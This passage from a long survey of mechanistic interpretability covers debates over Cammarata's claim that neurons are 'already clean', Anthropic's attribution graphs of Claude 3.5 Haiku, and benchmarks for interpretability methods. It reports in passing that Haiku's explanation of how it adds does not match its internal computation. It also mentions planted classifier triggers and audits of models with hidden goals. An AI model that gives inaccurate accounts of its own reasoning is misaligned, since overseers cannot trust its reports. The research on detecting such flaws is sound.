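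This is a serious problem for the claim that a shortage of neurons made InceptionV1 unreadable, because the improved network had no more neurons than the old one. It is weaker evidence about the old network, which could have used superposition that a better design made unnecessary. Cammarata's evidence about the original architecture comes from following its least legible neurons through training. He reports that they spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

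He also tried to force superposition to appear. According to Leiphone, he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still readable but had broader functions, and one did the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles. However, this was a fairly easy test for his view to pass. Packing unrelated features together helps only when they rarely occur together, and almost every photograph contains curves at several angles. Shrinking a layer that detects rare objects would be a harder test.

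Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses from its existing ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The sequence is easy to follow, but a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. The idea becomes testable if it predicts the order in which a neuron acquires its uses, or its next use, before anyone looks.

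### Neurons in language models

Cammarata extends the argument to current language models. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. The model, the tools and the standard all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the two results don't show how much of the improvement comes from cleaner neurons.

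He warns against taking the 90% too literally, since it depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that counts as one function or three is partly a matter of taste.

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), has firmer numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Cammarata is one of the study's five authors.

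Eighteen days later, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the pruning on 23 open models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* reports how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The group also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because every token passes through it. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share it must keep to 12%.

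A weaker version of the pruning result therefore holds, but it doesn't distinguish between superposition and Cammarata's account. A neuron can be inactive on most tokens and still fire for cats in one passage and cars in another.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the question by studying what neurons output, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, and its activation scales the list and can reverse its signs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B added "John" both for a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity, and an automated description based on those inputs had not mentioned the name. In the cases they sampled, a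 neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but thinks that having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even if features overlap in the residual stream.

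### What a written label predicts

A label such as "the *Titanic*" is a hypothesis about when a neuron will fire, and earlier researchers found two ways such hypotheses can be wrong. In 2021 Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, the disappointing result about single neurons that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite. They collected the sentences that most activated a neuron and often saw an obvious theme, but the theme could change when they repeated this with a different collection of text. Each collection covers only a narrow range of English, so a neuron that responds to something complicated can look simple within one collection.

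A plausible description may also fail when someone uses it to make predictions. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the descriptions from OpenAI's 2023 project. If a neuron is labelled "days of the week", it should fire for every day of the week and nothing else, and changing its activation should affect how the model handles those days. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the labelled concept.

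Tigges and colleagues ran similar tests on their own descriptions. A language model that had read only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. This is easier than it sounds, because a rough description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. It would take a more precise description to predict that the neuron fires for Colorado but not for Utah.

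A judge with high accuracy can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one in every 1,000 passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also flag 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be correct.

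Two further tests are more convincing. The researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its activations with values that the judge had guessed, token by token, from the description. Where the neuron was highly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. They also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. These are successful predictions about interventions and new inputs, which the definition of understanding used here requires. They apply to strong activations in one model, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

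The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs like these, and a label based on ordinary text is most likely to fail on them.

Incomplete labels can also be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

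### The reaction

The essay attracted enormous attention almost four weeks before the companion study appeared. An OpenAI researcher called it an important moment in the history of science. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, includes the skeptics' replies. Chris Potts, whose defence of interpretability came up earlier, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. As one of Huang's co-authors, he had already seen confident neuron descriptions fail. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

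Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how 286,000 of them combine to produce the next token. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

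He also has a commercial interest in the answer. Goodfire sells interpretability, and its product is more attractive if models are readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying the company or partnering with it, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. His commercial interest is a reason to want independent tests, although the essay also withdraws a result that helped make Cammarata's name and criticises sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire has used commercially.

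### Telling the two readings apart

The old and new labels for unit 55 make different predictions about pictures that nobody chose with either label in mind:

| Picture | If the neuron detects cats and cars | If it detects V shapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geese flying in a V | Weak response | Strong response |
| The rounded front of a Volkswagen Beetle | Strong response | Weak or negative response |
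| A round-faced cat looking at the camera | Strong response | Weak or negative response |

Foxes and fireboats are already evidence against the old label, but Cammarata found these examples while looking for a new one. It would be fairer to choose a large set of pictures in advance and check which label better predicts the neuron's response to each. Neither label might be clearly better. If cats and cars still activated the neuron more than equally V-shaped geese, the V shape would explain only part of the neuron's response.

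Settling the wider dispute requires evidence about what later neurons do. If researchers found several circuits that combine neurons to separate unrelated things, as the cat detector does in the four-neuron example, that would support superposition. A systematic search that found few such circuits, including in layers that handle rare objects, would support Cammarata's account.

His estimate that 90% of poles have one main job needs a different control. Researchers could mix the passages that most strongly activate two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same judge what the mixture has in common. If the judge often finds "one main job" there too, the 90% reflects the judge's tendency to find common themes more than it reflects what the neurons do. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the figure.

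### The four questions

Olah and colleagues claimed that one neuron in an image model responded to unrelated things and that the model had spread a car feature across dog neurons. Others treated these findings as standard evidence about neural networks in general, but two examples from one model can't support a claim that broad. Cammarata's claim that networks are "already clean" is just as broad, and the detailed evidence for it so far comes from a few models.

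New ways of producing artificial images, along with examining what lowers the neuron's value, changed how researchers understood the neuron. The improved images were new, but researchers could have tested the neuron on photographs of foxes, flames and fireboats in 2020.

Cammarata made the check himself, six and a half years after *Zoom In* and after a large research programme had grown up around the original reading. The incentives explanation fits this long delay, but it does not fit his willingness to overturn his own result or the fact that outsiders retested the pruning claim less than three weeks after Goodfire published it.

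Many neurons respond to things that people see as unrelated, and superposition may still explain some of these cases. The cat and car neuron is no longer good evidence for superposition, but the V shape explanation has not yet passed a test designed by anyone other than the person who proposed it.

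## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Even with a correct label for every neuron, we would not know how thousands of them combine to produce the next word. In March 2025, Anthropic published the best-known attempt to trace such combinations in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the case studies, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The most famous finding is that Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, can select the last word of a line before it writes the first word.

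### A readable substitute

The method relies on a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. This means it can replace the block. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

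Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a substitute model that makes mistakes. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

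With the attention patterns fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. A feature $s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to a later feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5, and another has 3 and −0.1. They contribute 1.0 and −0.3, so $t$ receives 0.7, and it becomes active if this is above its threshold.

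An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, traced back from one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

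The diagram describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself and checked whether the output changed as expected. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a word that rhymed and made sense.

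The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word itself. They also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line.

This account makes predictions that the researchers could test:

| Prediction | Intervention | Result |
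| --- | --- | --- |
| The planned word determines the ending | Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | Haiku can switch to "habit" |
| The plan also shapes the words before it | Do the same, then let Haiku rewrite the whole line | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| The plan is located at the line break | Suppress both candidates and add "green", at one token at a time | Only the line break had an effect |
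| Other poems work the same way | Add "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems | The line ended in the added word 70% of the time |

The third result is the most convincing. If adding the "green" features made the word more likely regardless of position, adding them at other positions should have worked too.

The 70% figure is harder to interpret, because it measures how often Haiku follows an artificial plan, not how often it makes its own. Some of the resulting lines don't rhyme. After "There once was a bot named Claude", the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". One line that Lindsey and colleagues list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or Haiku may not have planned.

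### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 shows two main routes that together give 95. One estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The approximate size of the answer was still right, but the last digit now matched 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, to match 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn against overinterpreting the first.

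Text with no obvious sum provided a better test. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, so predicting 1995 requires adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The explanation correctly predicted the effect of a new intervention on a very different kind of input, which is what understanding requires here.

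When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

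The traced account may not be the final description either. Other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. A transcoder could split this smooth structure into many separate features, each covering a few combinations of digits, which would look like a lookup table. But the model doesn't carry a 1 in either account.

### What the graphs leave out

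Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes and call those cases a biased sample, so the cases show what the method can find rather than what it usually finds. Most circuit papers disclose less about their failures.

The substitute is also far from a perfect copy. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues tested a complete substitute, without error nodes, on a smaller research model with 18 layers. After they excluded the easiest prompts, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the rest. In some graphs, error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. For example, the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling.

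The graphs also do not explain how the model forms its attention patterns, because the method holds them fixed. When asked in which of three years the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature marking the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on the attention patterns. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now offers graphs that include attention, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. These graphs cover a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

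The interventions are also a less demanding test than they look. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. The way they carried out the interventions guaranteed some of the agreement with the graphs, so they rightly put the most weight on changes in Haiku's output. When they made the same small change to the substitute model and Haiku, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over the following layers.

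Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. The rabbit diagram therefore has no equivalent of the 87% faithfulness score for the indirect object circuit. That score had problems, but it was a claim other researchers could dispute.

### Other groups try the method

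Two months after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for drawing attribution graphs of models whose weights anyone can download. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes the software, which its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

In August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint review, which Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. By then, several groups had built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings in small models, although the mechanisms were often less "exciting" than Haiku's. This was good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, but the review was not independent, because Anthropic researchers helped write it, including the section on replications.

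The review, whose introduction is by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, is still frank about the method's weaknesses. It raises the concern about lookup tables and helices, and describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but showing how it adds any two numbers takes many graphs or a different method. The review also reports that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

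### Looking for the plan in open models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that the rhyme account rests on "a small number of persuasive examples" from a model that outsiders can't examine. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler method. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated the average difference in activations at the end of the first line, then added it to the activations while the model generated the second line.

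Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In Gemma2 9B, a line ending "where true joy will sing" became one ending "bathed in a golden light". To test whether the rest of the line also led towards the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete what was left. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. But steering at the line break, where Haiku's plan had appeared, worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

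Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders on five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count something as a plan only if it both causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. The largest model met both conditions when completing a short sentence. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an", and suppressing them made it less likely to choose "an" over "a".

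Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Steering could make the larger models end on a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the lines they wrote under steering didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. The circuits suggest that these models begin the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme near the end. Hanna and Ameisen also found some shorter-range planning, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

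Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the information at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they examined, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations there. They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, although the uncertainty is large (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. Patching had almost no effect on all the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, because they relied on the rhyming word itself. Probing alone would therefore have suggested planning in some models that don't use the information at the line break.

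Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets. They disagree partly over what counts as a plan. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may make the model behave as if that line had ended differently. The second line would then change even if the model hadn't chosen a word such as "rabbit" in advance. A line can also lead towards its rhyme because its last few words form a set phrase, which would fit the short-range planning in Qwen. It would be useful to run both groups' tests on the same couplets and record how early in the line the wording starts to fit the new rhyme.

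### Publishing without access to the model

Anthropic published both papers on a website run by its own interpretability team. There, readers can explore interactive graphs, look at the text that activates each feature and judge whether the hand-made groups are reasonable, which a printed diagram rarely allows. Lindsey and colleagues thank 35 people for comments on an early version, including Nanda, Sharkey and others who have criticised circuit work.

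But a reader who comments on a draft can't insist on another experiment, and an interactive graph contains only the prompts its makers chose. Outsiders can't give Haiku a new couplet, suppress the supposed plan and see what happens. They can test the method and look for similar mechanisms in open models, but a different result in Qwen doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku. Only Anthropic can test its claims on Haiku itself. Its team has since been developing other tools, such as the method for reading a model's intermediate concepts that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) extend in *Circuits Updates*.

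Anthropic could have let a few outside researchers choose the poems and interventions while keeping Haiku's weights private. That would have provided much stronger evidence than more diagrams.

### The four questions

Lindsey and colleagues claimed that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line, and that it adds numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with a calculation of its last digit. They claimed to have found these mechanisms only in particular examples, though they suspected that similar ones operate elsewhere. Their interventions supported these limited claims.

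No check has overturned either account, but steering and patching at the line break showed that most of the open models tested don't store a usable rhyme plan there. Both techniques existed in 2025, and the tests needed only open models.

Maar and colleagues published 10 months after the original papers, Hanna and Ameisen after 13, and Ma and Rui after 14. The first two teams each included one of the original authors, while Ma and Rui worked independently at Stanford. The quick follow-up by colleagues and outsiders, together with the openly stated limits, fits the incentives explanation less well than the explanation that the subject is hard. Outsiders' lack of access to Haiku is a separate problem that goodwill among researchers can't solve.

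The evidence that Haiku plans still holds for the poems in which the team found planned words, and Gemma-3-27B is an independent example of a model that uses rhyme information at the line break. The addition features also led to a successful prediction far from ordinary arithmetic. It is still unknown how often Haiku plans, and whether its graphs would predict the results of tests designed by people outside the team.

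## Benchmarks for interpretability methods

Outsiders can't give Haiku a new couplet, but they can run Anthropic's method, or any other, on a shared set of problems and compare the scores. Elsewhere in machine learning, benchmarks usually score models by comparing their answers with labels written by people. Nobody can write such labels for the inner workings of a trained network, so an interpretability benchmark has to score methods without them.

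Researchers have tried four ways around this. They build networks whose workings they already know, agree on a measurable substitute for correctness, check whether a method performs a useful task better than a simple alternative, or test whether explanations help people.

### Networks with known circuits

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For "x a c x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the transformer, an MLP block in the first layer marks each token as x or not x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The researchers know what each part does because they wrote the program.

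Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore offers 86 small transformers trained to use the same circuits as compiled ones, with a penalty on contributions from anything outside the circuit. On these models, ACDC, a search method that removes connections and tests what changes, found the true circuits much better than an older method did. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a faster method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients.

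This may reveal little about language models, because each of these networks is tiny and does one job with one circuit. The penalty also discourages the backup heads and duplicate routes that complicated the work on GPT-2 small. As *InterpBench* argues, a method that fails on such easy cases can't be trusted on a large model, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will work there. Even which circuit counts as correct depends on the choice of ablation, as Miller and colleagues found with compiled networks.

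In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these models to test explanations as well as diagrams. They gave AI agents the correct circuit and asked what each component did. The agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the overall task in 83% of cases, but its descriptions of individual components averaged 0.59 out of 1. The component score is the better measure of whether the agents understood the circuit, because they also had examples of inputs and outputs, from which they could often have guessed the task without looking inside the network.

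### Shared tasks and a substitute for correctness

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, uses four ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks include indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science. Its circuit track asks a method to rank a model's components or connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to 50%, and measures faithfulness $f$ at each size $k$. It combines the results into two scores:

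$$\text{CPR} = \int f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the circuits do the task well. A low CMD (circuit-model distance) means that they behave like the full model, so CMD is the relevant score for explaining a model. If every circuit preferred the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, the CPR would be about 2, an excellent score. The CMD would be about 1, which is worse than the 0.75 that random circuits get on GPT-2's indirect object task.

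*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared the original methods with new entries from three teams. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, the best original method had reached a CMD of 0.03, and the best new entries reached 0.02. One of these new entries scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where an older method had scored 0.09. On the harder science questions, the best score in Llama was 0.18. There was no clear winner, but Arora and colleagues have since reported that RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the network, is the best attribution method on the benchmark.

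A good CMD doesn't guarantee that a method finds true circuits. One gradient method scored 0.78 on a test from InterpBench when it used average activations, and 0.73 when it used activations from a contrasting prompt. The ranking reversed on GPT-2's indirect object task, where the version using average activations had a CMD of 0.29 and the version using a contrasting prompt had 0.03 (lower is better). MIB ablates components with activations from contrasting prompts, which may favour methods that search in the same way.

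The other track asks where a model stores a particular variable, such as the country a city is in. Replacing that part of the activations for Paris with the corresponding part for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or the share of swaps that work as predicted. For Llama-3.1, Arad and colleagues give these averages across layers:

| What researchers swap | City's country | City's continent | Carrying the 1 | Position of the right answer |
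| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions found by DAS | 58% | 75% | 54% | 77% |
| Selected neurons | 53% | 68% | 47% | 66% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 50% | 64% | 38% | 58% |
| The whole activation | 47% | 53% | 35% | 46% |

Autoencoder features were no better than the neurons they were meant to improve on. But in this benchmark a neuron is any single number in a hidden state, so the result does not directly test Cammarata's claims about MLP neurons.

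The arithmetic column has a different problem. Anthropic's graphs of Haiku contained no step that carried a 1. If Llama doesn't carry a 1 either, a method that correctly finds no such step still gets a low score.

One team later raised the score for identifying the variable for a city's country from 58% to 70% by letting DAS use non-linear maps. Arad and colleagues warn that such a map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, which Sutter and colleagues had shown can happen. Sutter's flexible maps failed on unfamiliar names, so the most useful available check is MIB's private test for indirect objects, which contains such names. The team did not enter its maps for that task.

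### Comparison with simple methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, asked whether interpretability methods can compete with the obvious ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models, using descriptions of autoencoder features. Given a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, each method had to make the model work it into replies to unrelated instructions. A language model graded three things from 0 to 2: whether the reply included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

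$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A fluent reply that includes the concept but only partly follows the instruction scores 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A reply that ignores the instruction scores 0, no matter how often it mentions the concept.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The benchmark also tested whether methods could detect a concept, including in hard cases where a related word had a different meaning. One of the best detection methods took the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. The other methods had an advantage because they could learn from up to 144 examples of each concept, while the autoencoders had learned their features without labels. But someone who wants to control a model can usually produce 144 examples easily.

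Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that many autoencoder features had the wrong labels. They matched features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. These features steered the model nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, which shows that a bad label can make a good feature look useless. The results aren't directly comparable with AxBench, because the new concepts were better matched and often simpler. Prompting also did better on these concepts than on AxBench's, and it still outperformed the features, despite the claim in the paper's full title that autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines".

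Comparisons with neurons have also been unfair. A simple baseline is a useful test only if someone has tried to make it work, but Arora and colleagues found that earlier circuit studies had compared autoencoder features with the output values of an MLP block, each of which already mixes many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement, as good as autoencoder features.

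### Testing the tests for sparse autoencoders

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures and found that better reconstruction often didn't make them more useful. The Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, was slightly worse at reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures.

Two of those five were new. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on misleading data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. Researchers delete the features most closely tied to gender and check whether the probe gets better at recognising doctors. In targeted probe perturbation, they delete the features tied to one profession and check whether this harms a probe for that profession more than probes for the others.

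Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested both measures on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which allowed him to include an autoencoder whose features were exactly right. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders beat it. Better autoencoders tended to score worse on this measure when researchers deleted 500 features instead of the usual 10 (a rank correlation of −0.64). Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with autoencoder quality at the usual setting. In a real language model, both scores fell during training when researchers deleted 500 features.

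Chanin recommends abandoning both measures, which weakens the case for the Matryoshka design but leaves its other three wins intact. He found a probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets the most reliable. But only 7 of 34 scores distinguished four similar Matryoshka variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Developers who choose between similar designs from a single run may therefore be choosing mostly by luck. Reconstruction can be measured precisely but matters less than usefulness, and the measures closer to usefulness are often too noisy to guide small improvements.

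### Whether explanations help people

An explanation should help someone predict what a network will do. Borowski and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people images that strongly activated part of an image classifier, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People who saw ordinary photographs were right 92% of the time, compared with 82% for those who saw artificial images of the kind researchers had used to label neurons.

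Guessing would give 50%, so the artificial images helped. But the photographs were meant as a simple baseline, and they were also quicker to use. The result fits Cammarata's later finding that artificial images had misled him about the neuron for cats and cars. The test meets this report's definition of understanding unusually well.

Casper and his colleagues set people a harder task with their planted triggers, which make an image classifier give a wrong answer whenever a certain patch, style or object appears. They also tried 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image, but these often missed the trigger even in images that contained it. In 2024, Casper and others ran a competition for new ways to help paid online workers identify the triggers. Entrants set a new record, but the organisers concluded that helping people find such flaws reliably was still difficult.

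The contest organisers plant known flaws in an otherwise natural network, so researchers can check whether their methods find them. The planted flaws may still differ from natural ones because the organisers design them to be describable in a few words. Later audits apply the same idea to language models with hidden goals.

### Agents that agree with the experts

AI agents can now run interpretability experiments, and one way to test them is to check whether they reach the same conclusions as published papers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this on six circuit tasks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of each circuit and designed its own experiments to work out their roles. Another model judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the experts'. The agent seemed competitive with the human analyses,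 though it rarely matched them perfectly. Overall, it did no better than Claude did when given a fixed set of experimental results in a single prompt.

The experts' accounts proved unreliable as a standard for scoring agents. One paper had labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages, the preceding token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would have lost points for disagreeing with the paper.

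Claude could also recite the indirect object circuit from memory, including the heads' numbers and roles, but it never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments. To test whether it relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude did depend on the results. At lower levels, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude could interpret the results despite the noise or because it filled the gaps from memory. This is why Khan and colleagues left the indirect object models out of their benchmark.

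Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group heads that can replace one another. They scored groupings from −1 to 1. On the task of identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. On a task about coloured objects, the experts' groups scored only 0.02. The test can show that a grouping is poor, but not whether the heads are named correctly, since heads with interchangeable weights would pass under any name.

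### From one model to another

Most benchmarks score a method on a handful of models, and circuit papers often study only one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what should carry over from one model to another. He distinguishes five ways mechanisms in different models might correspond: they may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, interact with similar components, or have a similar geometry in the weights.

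He tested two of these on heads that attend to the preceding token, using four sizes of Pythia model, each trained nine times from different random starting points. These heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the preceding token. The heads' positions varied considerably more, even between runs that differed only in their starting point.

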